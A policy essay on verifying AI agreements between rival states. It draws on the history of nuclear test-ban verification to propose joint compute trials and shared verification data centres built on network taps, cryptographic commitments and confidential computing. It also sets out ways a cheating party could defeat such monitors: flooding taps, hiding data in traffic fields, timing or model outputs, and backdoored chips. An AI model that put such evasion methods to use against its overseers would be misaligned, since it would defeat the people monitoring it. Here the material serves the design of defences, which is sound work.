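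Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. For the claim about testing, oversight could mean inspectors reading the developer's records and questioning its staff. A cryptographic proof could show that the score came from the model the developer had committed to. Infrastructure could include hardware in the data centre that records which model ran. Each approach has a weakness, because staff may lie to inspectors, a proof may cover the wrong model, and someone may tamper with the hardware.

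The two governments cannot yet check the agreement Bessent described in Shenzhen. They would first have to define a "major" military operation and decide what a person must do to count as "involved", including whether approving a list of targets in two seconds is enough. Even with clear definitions, armies are unlikely to show a rival how they make military decisions. Checking a claim about the testing of civilian models would be a better first exercise.

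Shih and colleagues are cautious about research that both countries can trust, saying that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding practical, mutually acceptable arrangements will take further research, testing and engagement with public authorities and industry. That affects who should attend the talks. Engineers can explain how a tap works, but a security agency has to decide what data may leave a building, and a chipmaker has to say what it can manufacture. The Geneva meeting went off course without enough technical experts on the Chinese side. A meeting of engineers alone might go more smoothly, but nobody there could approve a test.

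## Running joint trials before there is an agreement

In talks, a government can learn what its rival claims it would accept. In a joint trial, engineers from both sides test how well their equipment works by bringing it to one place and measuring the same thing. No rival states seem to have held a joint trial for AI computing yet. The United States and the Soviet Union held one for measuring nuclear explosions in 1988, after arguing for thirty years about how to check limits on nuclear tests.

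### Three inspections or seven

The argument began with a joint study in the summer of 1958, when scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to compare ways of detecting a nuclear test, including air samples and seismographs, which record tremors in the ground. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the scientists concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and how to decide whether a suspicious tremor needed an inspection.

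The day after the scientists finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The resulting moratorium lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists uncertainty about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing among the problems that hindered the treaty talks.

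The hardest problem was that a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. Its early figure of 20 visits a year was based on sampling a fifth of them, which implies about 100 unexplained tremors a year on Soviet territory. When the Soviet Union offered any visits, it usually offered three. By February 1963, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Americans had come down to seven and the Soviets were talking about two or three.

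Suppose a state hid five tests among 100 unexplained tremors, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test. They would have a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one test in three visits, 31 per cent in seven and 68 per cent in 20. Better seismology would also make each visit more useful. If scientists could explain all but 35 of the tremors, seven visits would cover a fifth of the remainder, the same share as 20 visits among 100 tremors.

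Research may have helped lower the American figure in this way. At the time, *Towards a Test Ban*, in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, took the request for seven visits as a tacit admission that, after advances in detection, a treaty needed very few. But no calculation could determine how much risk a government should accept. An essay in War on the Rocks describes both three and seven as political judgements about that risk.

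The two sides disagreed about how many inspections the United States had offered. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts two informal conversations, without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten inspections, but the Soviets said they had heard two to four and kept citing that figure as an American offer.

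Scientists from both countries had also suggested automatic seismic stations, called "black boxes". Kennedy's science adviser told him that these couldn't replace inspections because too little was known about Soviet earthquakes. Trial stations on Soviet soil could have supplied some of that knowledge, whatever the treaty's final terms. Instead, the governments bargained over how far the boxes could replace inspectors.

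On 15 July 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes the American envoy Averell Harriman, who thought Khrushchev wanted a treaty quickly so that he could isolate China. Ten days later the negotiators initialled a treaty that needed no inspectors. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground testing legal.

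### What the United States could learn alone

Meanwhile, the United States was studying underground explosions through Vela Uniform, the seismic branch of Project Vela. The programme equipped well over a hundred stations around the world with standard seismographs, but none in the Soviet Union. It also set off explosions, and one of them revealed a serious problem with measuring Soviet tests from a distance.

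Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion, called its yield, from the strength of the waves it sends through the earth. The formula is roughly

M = A + B log q + correction,

where M is the measured strength, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B come from earlier explosions of known size. The correction allows for differences in the rock. Hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens the waves, so an explosion in colder rock looks bigger than an equal one in Nevada. In 1965, the Longshot test in Alaska had a yield of 80 kilotons. As van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification*, the Nevada formula put it at 300.

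American scientists could find this error alone, but they couldn't measure the right correction for Soviet sites without a Soviet explosion of known yield. The correction became important in 1974, when the two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty required each side to give the other data on past tests, including yields, but only after ratification. American senators held up ratification partly because they doubted anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately. The two sides didn't exchange the data until June 1988.

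In the meantime, the US government had to guess the correction. In 1977 an official panel chose one about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it didn't want to miss a violation. This made false accusations more likely, and between 1981 and 1990 successive administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Officials also misdescribed the remaining uncertainty. Seismic estimates were supposed to be accurate to within a factor of two, so that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Defence officials told Congress this meant that a test measured at 150 might really have been 300. But according to van der Vink and Paine, a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or lower. Combining three independent kinds of seismic measurement would have reduced the factor from 2 to about 1.5, but some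 of the waves are much easier to record from inside the testing country.

Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that took part in this dispute, so his account is not neutral. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) was more cautious. It ruled out major Soviet violations, but found the record consistent with either full compliance or a few slight breaches.

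### American instruments on Soviet soil

The Soviet Union agreed to host an American seismograph before the Americans installed one there. In 1979, during talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the American delegation proposed installing a station in the Russian city of Obninsk whether or not the talks succeeded. The Soviets agreed a few months later, but by then the Soviet Union had sent troops into Afghanistan, and new American controls on technology exports prevented the United States from supplying the equipment.

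Private scientists got further. In May 1986, the NRDC agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three temporary seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. According to Columbia University, which later interviewed the project's American leader, Thomas Cochran, the project aimed to show that seismic stations could verify a much lower limit on test size. In 1988, the project set up three stations around the Nevada site and recorded chemical explosions of ten tons each.

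The stations were installed while the Soviet Union was observing its own halt to testing, which it had offered to make permanent if the United States joined. The United States declined, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after 19 months. Members of Congress then proposed a government network of 12 stations on Soviet territory. The White House rejected the idea, even though it was criticising seismologists for having no data from there.

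So the project changed what the governments knew they could do, but didn't change American policy on testing. It also led to a more durable joint programme, which a consortium of American universities, the US Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy started in April 1988 with plans for about 20 permanent stations. Scientists had shown that the Soviet authorities would accept foreign instruments near a secret site, and other scientists built on that without waiting for a treaty.

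### Two explosions, measured by both sides

The governments began negotiating in Geneva in 1987 and agreed that December to hold their own trial, the Joint Verification Experiment. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that the United States had insisted on a method called Corrtex and the Soviet Union had wanted seismic measurements, so the agreement allowed both. The two sides also promised to write the methods into the verification rules if they proved accurate.

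Corrtex uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the explosion. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments measure how fast the cable shortens. Engineers then estimate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. At a depth of 700 metres, an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the explosion can change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

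Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a nuclear test on 17 August 1988, and American scientists went to Kazakhstan for another in September. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, both teams measured each explosion on site, and staff from the two countries' weapons laboratories had never worked together before.

The Corrtex readings from the American explosion were embarrassing. Press reports put them at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, though the US government said the test had stayed below it. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the yield the Americans had planned. If 140 was right, Corrtex was 11 to 16 per cent too high, well within the 30 per cent error its supporters claimed.

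One explosion in each country was far too few to show which method was better. The public couldn't check the results of the Soviet test because the United States refused to release its yield. Van der Vink and Paine say that Moscow had given permission. The former American negotiator said only that the talks had never produced an agreement to release it.

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols in June 1990. The protocols let each side monitor the other's tests above 50 kilotons with on-site shock-wave measurements and seismic stations inside the testing country, and send inspectors to tests above 35 kilotons. The Senate committee explained that a state hiding an illegal test would now have to make it look smaller than 35 or 50 kilotons, rather than just smaller than 150. One possible method, muffling a 300-kiloton explosion in a huge underground cavity, would take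 years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The committee thought that on-site measurements were generally more accurate and that seismic stations inside the country might add little. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic methods could do about as well. The experiment didn't settle the disagreement, and the protocols kept both methods.

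The committee also found that no agency had completed a full assessment of the spying risks, even though Soviet scientists had visited the Nevada site two years earlier. The protocols did include precautions, such as escorts for foreign staff and devices to stop the equipment from collecting more than necessary.

### Technical work that waited for a treaty

Other groups tested verification methods when no agreement was close. The Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together seismologists from East and West, began meeting in Geneva in 1976. Each country ran its own stations, and the experts jointly designed a system for exchanging the data. They tested it in large technical trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. Negotiators drew on this work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. The treaty has not entered into force, but much of its monitoring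 network is running. The U.S. Department of Energy cited the maturity of the network's technologies as one reason for selecting them.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to let international inspectors confirm that a sealed container held nuclear material taken from weapons without learning how the weapons had been designed. National laboratories contributed detectors and security expertise. The three parties agreed on what to measure, demonstrated equipment that showed only a pass or a fail, and drafted a model agreement. Neither government signed an agreement based on it, and the methods never went into routine use.

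Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a country dismantling a nuclear weapon, and British experts played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon. They also developed a detector together. The two countries had no treaty in prospect, so the project is little evidence of whether trials lead to agreements. It shows that a state can rehearse an inspection without showing anyone a real warhead, and that friendly states can hold these rehearsals long before a rival is willing to join.

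### Did the trials cause the agreements?

The table compares the cases.

| Case | What states did alone | What they did together | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection research, 1958–63 | The United States funded seismology | Scientists compared detection methods in Geneva | A moratorium, then a treaty that left out underground tests |
| Group of Scientific Experts, from 1976 | Countries ran their own stations | They tested an international data exchange | A complete ban, signed in 1996 but not in force |
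| Scientists' seismic stations, from 1986 | The Soviet Union paused its own tests | American and Soviet scientists ran stations near test sites | No treaty directly, but a larger joint network |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Each side developed its preferred method | Both measured one explosion in each country | New protocols and ratification in 1990 |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | National laboratories built detectors | The parties demonstrated equipment and drafted rules | No agreement |
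| UK-Norway exercises, from 2007 | Each country trained its own team | They staged a mock inspection and built a detector | No agreement, and none was planned |

The 1988 experiment is the trial most likely to have caused an agreement. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that its success led to ratification. The evidence for a link is good, because the two governments had promised in advance to use accurate methods, and the protocols included the methods they tested. The Senate committee also reported that on-site measurements had helped American experts correct their estimates of Soviet yields. In 1990 the administration stopped calling Soviet violations "likely".

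However, the treaty was already 14 years old when the experiment took place, and both countries said they were observing its limit. Some research came before the agreement, but Ringdal and Marshall (1989) note that the 1974 signing turned scientists' attention to estimating yields. The experiment became possible only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and relations improved. After the experiment, the protocols took almost two more years.

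Van der Vink and Paine go further, arguing that verification was mostly a pretext for the Reagan and Bush administrations, which wanted to avoid tighter limits on testing. Corrtex suited that aim because it requires preparation at a known site and can't detect a secret test. Frank Gaffney, who had just left the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials welcomed this weakness, because time spent on experiments like these made it easier to hold off a complete ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, however, says the Reagan administration rejected the 1970s treaties because of concerns about verification.

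Both accounts could be partly right, since officials who disliked a test ban could also have had honest doubts about measurement. Either way, political change seems to have caused both the experiment and the ratification. The experiment probably made ratification easier by giving negotiators procedures both sides had used and senators fewer reasons to object. The Trilateral Initiative also had procedures, but the two governments never signed the agreement they needed to use them.

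A government's reason for running a joint AI trial should therefore be that political openings can be short and the procedures take years to work out, not that success will produce a treaty. The governments involved should also agree on an end date and on what decision the results will inform, to guard against the tactic Gaffney described.

### AI pilots so far

The existing AI pilots involve companies, research groups and friendly governments, and no rival state appears as a participant in their published accounts. The main pilots test equipment for checking what a cluster has done, except for OpenMined's demonstration with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

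Amodo Design's H200 pilot re-runs declared work. The pilot's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates for the whole system, but the company has published measurements for one component, which turns recorded traffic into hashes.

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested this component on a link carrying 400 gigabits (about 50 gigabytes) per second. A 32-core server using the faster methods kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger. None of the methods kept up with 64-byte packets, because a full link can carry almost 600 million of them a second. A specialised network processor did worse, reaching only about 162 gigabits per second regardless of packet size.

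Amodo was testing its own prototype, but the weaknesses it reports are informative. A Prover could flood the link with tiny packets to make the recorder miss something, so a tap should raise an alarm whenever it drops traffic. Amodo also notes that this design would need something like a full server for every link. Some data centres already use links twice as fast, and links four times as fast are arriving.

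The fastest methods in the tests also raise a problem of trust, because they use a secret key. Anyone with the key can produce a valid record, so the Verifier would want to keep it from the Prover. But without the key, the Prover can't confirm that the records match its traffic. BLAKE3 doesn't need a secret key, but it was much slower on ordinary packets. The two sides would have to settle this before a joint trial started, perhaps by each running its own recorder.

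Lucid Computing's testbed uses servers with Nvidia's H100 chips inside a research cluster. The government-funded team controls the test plan, which should make the tests more demanding than a company demonstration. But the attackers are working with a company that wants the equipment to succeed, and they are unlikely to use an intelligence service's most valuable methods.

### A first trial for AI

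A trial between rivals could start much smaller than these proposals for whole data centres. Suppose two states rent eight ordinary servers, containing 64 AI chips in total, in a building used for nothing else. They train a small model with published code on public text, so neither side risks exposing commercial or military secrets. They choose chips that both countries may legally use there and get the export licences first, because otherwise the trial could end the way the Obninsk station did.

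One side plays the Prover and the other the Verifier. Cankaya's draft design offers a useful structure because it separates collecting evidence from judging it. In this design, network taps record the traffic and immediately commit to the records, and machines with no outside connection later check a random sample of them. Each side can attach its own tap to the same cable and compare the hashes.

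The trial could then run like this:

1. Both sides run several honest sessions and tell each other exactly what the cluster did. AI chips can give slightly different answers when they repeat the same calculation, so these sessions show how much difference is normal. The two sides use them to agree on how large a difference should raise an alarm.
2. The Prover runs 360 one-hour sessions, which takes 15 days without breaks. In 60 of them, chosen at random, it makes a false declaration. It seals a record of the truth with a cryptographic commitment before each session.
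3. The Verifier examines its evidence and marks each session as honest or false. Only then does the Prover open the sealed record.
4. The two sides swap roles and repeat the trial, if possible in the other country.

The planted lies should resemble ways a state might cheat. In 20 sessions the Prover could run an undeclared job on three of the chips. In another 20 it could add undeclared training data, and in the last 20 it could train for longer than declared. The Verifier would know the three types of cheating, but not which sessions contained them.

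A perfect score in a short trial proves little. If the Verifier raised no false alarms in 20 honest sessions, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With no false alarms in 300 honest sessions, that upper limit falls to about 1 per cent. Even a 1 per cent rate would produce around ten false accusations a year in a regime that checked 1,000 honest sessions annually. The 1988 experiment couldn't measure error rates because each side hosted only one explosion, but AI sessions are cheap enough to repeat.

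The same calculation applies to missed lies. If the Verifier caught all 60 lies, it could still be missing up to about 5 per cent of such lies in general. For each type, with only 20 examples, it could be missing up to 14 per cent. The sides should therefore report each type separately and run more sessions for the types that matter most.

The Verifier also has to decide how much work to re-run. If a fraction f of the recorded segments is false and the Verifier checks n of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. A chance of about 95 per cent requires about 60 checks if 5 per cent of the segments are false, and about 300 if only 1 per cent are. This assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it, which the trial would test. It also assumes that the Prover hasn't kept traffic away from the tap, so power sensors should run alongside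 the tap.

To measure leaks, the Prover could choose one of eight settings for each session, such as the amount of data the model processes at once, and leave it out of the declaration. A separate team on the Verifier's side would receive everything that left the building and try to guess the setting. Random guessing would be right for about 45 of the 360 sessions. It would reach 60 or more in about one in a hundred trials, so a score that high would be strong evidence of a leak.

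Some leaks appear only when someone combines many results. The War on the Rocks essay warns that a series of harmless-looking compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that better AI could later extract more from stored data. The guessing team should try again with the full record at the end of the trial, and once more a year later with newer tools. The security agencies on both sides should finish their own risk assessments before the first foreign engineer arrives.

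Before the trial, the two sides would also write down what counts as success. They might require the Verifier to catch at least 90 per cent of each type of lie, with no more than three false alarms in 300 honest sessions and no sign of a leak. They should agree to publish the results and the raw figures whatever the outcome, so that neither side can release only the results that suit it. If the equipment passed, they could repeat the trial on a larger cluster with outside attackers. If it failed, engineers would know which part to repair, and neither state would have risked a secret or accused the other of breaking a treaty.

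If governments aren't ready to meet each other's engineers officially, universities could run the first joint trials. The 1986 seismologists worked through a private organisation and a national academy, two years before the official experiment. They still needed permission from the Soviet authorities, but their governments didn't have to agree on a treaty or even on its purpose. AI researchers would likewise need permission from their own governments.

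## Building shared verification infrastructure

A joint trial can avoid exposing secrets by training a harmless model on public text, but an agreement would cover models, data and code that neither state will show the other. To check those, the two states would need something like the shared verification data centre that Harack and colleagues propose.

### Checking one training run

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10^26 operations, and a state declares a run of 6 × 10^25. (The figures in this example are invented.) The size of a run is roughly

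operations = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The state says its model has 500 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, which gives the declared total. It says the run took 20,000 chips 87 days.

The state might have trained for longer than it says, or trained a larger model. It might also have started from a model it had partly trained in secret, so that the declared run was only the last part of a run above the limit.

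Harack and colleagues' procedure, combined with re-running random segments of the work, would check the declaration like this:

1. During the run, the Prover's machines save a snapshot of the training every 12.5 minutes, or about 10,000 in total. They hash each snapshot, the code, and the data used since the previous snapshot. The Verifier receives only the hashes, which are the cryptographic commitments.
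2. After the run, the Verifier picks 60 of the 10,000 segments at random. The Prover couldn't have known which ones to prepare, and it can't alter them now without changing their hashes.
3. The Prover encrypts the snapshots, data and code for those segments, along with the first snapshot and the finished model, and takes them to the shared site. It sends the decryption keys separately.
4. Machines at the site decrypt the material, hash it again and compare the hashes with the commitments.
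5. The machines re-run each segment from its opening snapshot and check that they arrive at its closing one. They also confirm that the first snapshot of the whole run contains only random starting values, and they run the Verifier's secret tests on the finished model.
6. The site releases a yes or a no to each agreed question, such as whether the run stayed below the limit. It then deletes the material.

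Re-running the segments takes most of the effort. With 1,000 chips as fast as the Prover's, the site would need about ten days. The Prover would also need about 70,000 terabytes of storage to save 10,000 full snapshots of this training run, at roughly 7 terabytes each. It could save fewer snapshots, but each segment would then be longer and take the site longer to re-run.

Re-running the declared segments can show that they were reported accurately, but not that there were no others. To rule out others, the Verifier has to account for all of the cluster's time. If the declared segments cover 87 of the 120 days the cluster was running, the Prover must also produce commitments for the other 33. This works only if no machine in the Prover's data centre can do substantial work without leaving a commitment, which is why Harack and colleagues want both sides to inspect the data centre too.

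In a stricter version, the Prover's data centre would lock the finished model with two keys, one from each side. The Prover couldn't use the model until the checks were over and the Verifier released its key, and the Verifier would never get a readable copy. Every day of delay would cost the Prover money, so it would have a reason to clear up discrepancies quickly. But the Verifier could also use a minor discrepancy as a pretext to delay its rival's model. States that chose this version would need to agree on a deadline for releasing the key.

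The procedure works only for rules that a computer can check from digital records. It also works less well for models that use the internet while running, because data can enter and leave through the websites they visit.

### Where the commitments come from

Harack and colleagues describe two ways for the Prover's machines to produce commitments. One is confidential computing, in which the AI chip attests which code it ran and hashes the data going in and out. The other is new network hardware, a device on the cables that hashes the traffic between groups of chips.

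| | Confidential computing | Network hardware |
|---|---|---|
| What exists | Some recent AI chips already have it | Designs and early prototypes |
| Works with older chips | Only if they have the feature | Yes |
| What it records | The code and data on the chip | Whatever crosses the cable |
| Whom the Verifier must trust | The chip's designer and manufacturer | The device's makers, unless each side can watch the other's equipment |
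| A likely way to cheat | Extract the chip's secret key and sign false records | Hide information in permitted traffic, or send it by another route |

Confidential computing is closer to ready, but Nvidia did not design the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which a Prover could attempt in its own building. Network hardware avoids relying on the AI chips, but the links between individual chips are too fast to record in full. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest recording only what enters and leaves each *pod*, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work on one task together. In the example, this would capture the snapshots and the training data but none of the calculation in between, so the Verifier would rely on the re-run segments to check that.

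A state could use both. If a cheat has a 20 per cent chance of defeating one system and a 5 per cent chance of defeating the other, Harack and colleagues calculate that it has a 1 per cent chance of defeating both. That figure is correct only if the two systems fail independently. Both depend on people inspecting the same building, so a corrupt inspector or an undiscovered room could defeat both.

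*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the most detailed recent design for network hardware. It puts a device at the boundary of the data centre that is meant to be acceptable to both sides even though there is no processor they both trust. Each side supplies some of the parts, and optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without electronics, let each side watch what the other's parts send. The Prover can therefore confirm that only hashes go to the Verifier.

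The device also has to stop the Prover from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. Internet traffic contains fields that a sender can fill with almost any number, so the device overwrites them with random ones. Both sides contribute to these numbers, because either side could hide messages in numbers it chose alone. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, so neither can control the result. The device then combines the two, writing 1 where their digits differ and 0 where they match. If the Prover chose 1011 and the Verifier chose 0110, the device would write 1101. The device also sends the traffic out on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between packets can't carry a message.

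Hidden data is harder to remove from the model's answers. A model can often continue a sentence in several equally plausible ways, and a Prover could encode secret data in the choice. Re-running the answers catches most of this, but small differences between calculations leave room for roughly 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

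This is a worst case, in which the whole cluster is busy and the Prover controls every answer. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would shrink the leak towards zero. Engineers can already do this on identical hardware with identical settings, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does it for one of its large models. A treaty could require such software, but the Prover would then have to record its settings in detail.

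### A smaller version

Baker and colleagues call for small *trusted clusters* that both sides can physically secure. These machines would analyse the recordings from network taps and re-run samples of the declared work. They would do part of the shared data centre's job and differ from it mainly in size.

A larger cluster can check more. With 200 chips, re-running the 60 segments in the example would take 52 days instead of ten. To finish in ten days, the Verifier could check only 12 segments, and its chance of catching a Prover that had falsified 5 per cent of its segments would drop from about 95 to 46 per cent. The cluster also needs nearly 90 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold one snapshot. If it is arranged differently from the Prover's, it may get slightly different results, which makes small falsifications harder to spot.

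A small cluster is easier to guard and replace than a large one. Two states could put one in each country, close to the data centres it checks, so that the Verifier's secret tests would have to cross a border but the Prover's model would not. For a first agreement on commercial models, this may be better than a large shared building, since the Prover has more to lose than the Verifier if the tests are fairly ordinary.

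### Location and physical control

The first decision is where to put the facility, because its location affects most later decisions. The host can watch which equipment enters the building and which signals leave it. If the Prover hosts the facility, the Verifier will worry that someone may steal its tests or tamper with the results, while the Prover will worry about the security of its models if the Verifier is the host.

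Harack and colleagues think that a third country, not closely aligned with either side, may be one of the best places for the data centre. Guards from both rivals could control the building together, so that in normal operation nothing went in or out unless both agreed. Embassies are similar, in that the country that owns one usually provides its guards. But embassy guards can't stop the host's army, and neither could the guards of a data centre, so the parties have to plan for the possibility that the host will seize the data centre.

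The host could also threaten to close the building unless it got something in return. Several sites in different countries would weaken that threat and allow a second check when the parties disputed a result, but each would need its own guards, inspectors and trusted equipment. Two sites seem a sensible minimum for an important agreement, because with only one, a fire or a quarrel with the host would stop all the checks.

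### Supplying the chips

The two sides next have to decide who makes the machines. The shared site needs confidential computing even if the Prover's own data centre uses network hardware instead, because both sides' secrets will be on the same computers. Confidential computing is somewhat safer at the shared site because joint guards stop either side from taking a chip away and attacking it in private. But the guards can't remove a backdoor that the manufacturer built into the chip.

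Nobody can rule out such a backdoor by examining a finished leading-edge chip, for the reasons given earlier. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys the ways to protect a chip from design to the end of production and concludes that no single technique is sufficient. An attacker might hide malicious circuits in a component that the designer bought from another firm, alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors, or swap the silicon inside the package, and no software update can repair such changes.

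Jointly manufactured chips are easier to trust when they are made with an older process, because both sides can watch the production and then image samples of the simpler chips. Older factories also have fewer valuable secrets. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the chip designer Nvidia owe part of their lead to trade secrets, and their governments would probably treat a rival's engineers on a leading production line as an economic and military threat.

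The disadvantage of jointly made chips is their speed. If they were 100 times slower than the Prover's, a site with 1,000 of them would need almost three years to re-run the 60 segments. They are much better suited to jobs that don't need the highest performance, such as controlling what leaves the building.

This suggests using jointly made chips to control what data leaves the site and to store the cryptographic keys, while faster commercial chips do the heavy calculation. A backdoor in a commercial chip would then have trouble sending anything out. It could still falsify an answer, so the site could run the same segment of a computation on American and Chinese chips and compare the results, allowing for small differences in rounding. Falsifying an answer undetected would then require both manufacturers to collude.

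Ilhan and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with the strictest protection for the chips whose failure would do the most damage. They also suggest that neutral third parties could do some of the checking, and that manufacturers could share data in ways that protect their secrets. These arrangements might eventually let rivals trust faster chips, but older chips made jointly seem safer for the exits.

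### Inspection and monitoring

Before the site opens, inspectors from both sides would confirm that the building matches its plans and that every machine and cable is the one they approved. It may be easier to build on an empty plot. Reusing an existing building would save construction work, but inspectors would have to search every part of it for hidden wires and transmitters.

Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to do most of their work at the beginning. Afterwards, they would return when someone replaced equipment, when one side demanded a visit, and at random. Between visits, cameras, microphones, radar and vibration sensors could watch for tampering. The machines could also answer a coded signal every few seconds, so that disconnecting one to modify it would interrupt the replies.

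However, an interruption wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated, because chips also fail by accident. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses figures from Meta that imply about one unexpected failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use. A site with 1,000 chips would therefore have a failure roughly every two days. If inspectors had to fly in for each repair, the site would spend much of its time waiting for them. The parties could instead keep a sealed store of spare parts that both had already inspected, and station a small joint team on site to install them.

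The monitors can themselves leak data. Someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second may be able to recover data from the chip, even when confidential computing is on. Averages over longer periods are much safer and can still show that a machine is doing more work than it should.

Cutting the building off from all outside networks would prevent many leaks, but it would also make the monitors harder to trust. If no camera feed can leave, people outside can't tell whether someone has disabled the cameras. The parties could permit a few narrow kinds of outgoing signal and watch them closely. Harack and colleagues mention that the results themselves could be communicated very simply, by raising a flag that each side can see from far outside the building.

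### Changing the software

Both sides would review the site's software before it ran, and the machines could then attest that they were running the approved version. But software needs repairs, and an urgent repair could introduce a backdoor.

One solution is to make the machines reject any change that several parties haven't digitally signed. Harack and colleagues discuss this kind of shared control for licences that unlock AI chips, and choosing a voting rule poses the same problem here. If five parties hold one key each and all five must sign, any of them can block a repair, and losing one key prevents all further changes. If three signatures are enough, the site can still be updated after two keys are lost, but three parties can make changes that the other two oppose.

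Neither rival is likely to accept a rule that lets others change the software around its secrets without its consent. Every change should therefore require both rivals' signatures, and each should keep a secure backup of its key. But either side should be able to stop the machines alone. These rules would let one side obstruct the checks by refusing repairs or shutting down the site too often, but everyone would see it doing so, and this would be far less dangerous than a secret change to the software.

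### If a party leaves

Either side may eventually leave the agreement, possibly during a crisis in which it also tries to seize the facility. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device there that can store data, without asking the other.

Granting this right carries fairly little risk at a site that only runs checks, because the Prover still has its original data at home and both sides have the commitments. If someone wiped the machines by mistake, the Prover could bring the same material again and the checks could start over. The main loss would be the equipment. A Prover that had locked its finished model with two keys would be in a worse position, because it would have to train the model again if the agreement collapsed before the Verifier released its key.

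States could also discourage leaving by arranging for any state that left to lose some of its computing power. Harack and colleagues consider putting large amounts of computing for training and everyday use in neutral data centres, alongside the machines that check it. The two sides could move their chips there gradually and in equal steps, so that neither took a large risk first. This would make the promise more credible, but it requires far more trust than a building for occasional checks. It also makes the right to wipe much harder to grant, since one side could use it to destroy the other's work.

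### Checking the checkers' code

The Verifier brings its own code to the site, and that code may do more than it should. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether a military model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. The test returns only a yes or a no, but from a no the Verifier would learn how to hide its vehicles.

A Verifier allowed unlimited questions could slowly reconstruct a secret from the answers, since twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. The agreement should therefore limit the number of questions as well as their content.

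The Prover will want to inspect the Verifier's tests, but seeing all of them would help it cheat. It could use a program to inspect them instead. Then the Verifier would want to know whether that program was stealing its questions, and might ask to check it with another program, and so on without end. Harack and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem, but they suggest several ways to limit it:

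- Neutral experts could read the secret parts and report whether they match their stated purpose.
- Anyone could help to develop public meta-evaluations. A dishonest tester could design around them, but that would take extra work.
- Several states could write their own private checks and compare the results. If one state's check disagreed with the rest, experts could look at it more closely.
- The site could replace parts of a secret test at random with public parts that are supposed to do the same job. If the results changed sharply, the secret part was probably doing something else.
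- The Verifier could commit to its test before learning how the Prover would check it. It would then have to submit to checks that it hadn't prepared for, or refuse and look guilty.

The last of these also works in the other direction, because a Prover that refuses a harmless test looks as if it has something to hide. But a refusal is hard to interpret when outsiders can't see the test. A Prover might reject the camouflage question for a good reason, and the Verifier might still present the refusal as evidence of cheating. The parties could reduce such disputes by agreeing in advance which subjects tests may cover.

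Neutral experts seem the most practical way to stop the regress, since a person can notice that a question is odd even if nobody wrote a rule against it. Some companies, including Microsoft and Huawei, already let governments study sensitive source code in tightly controlled rooms. But an expert's memory can't be erased, so Harack and colleagues consider restrictions that range from a ban of some years on working for AI companies to living in isolation near the site. They think the extreme versions would be unworkable in most cases, so states would probably have to save human experts for serious disputes and accept some risk from the automated tests.

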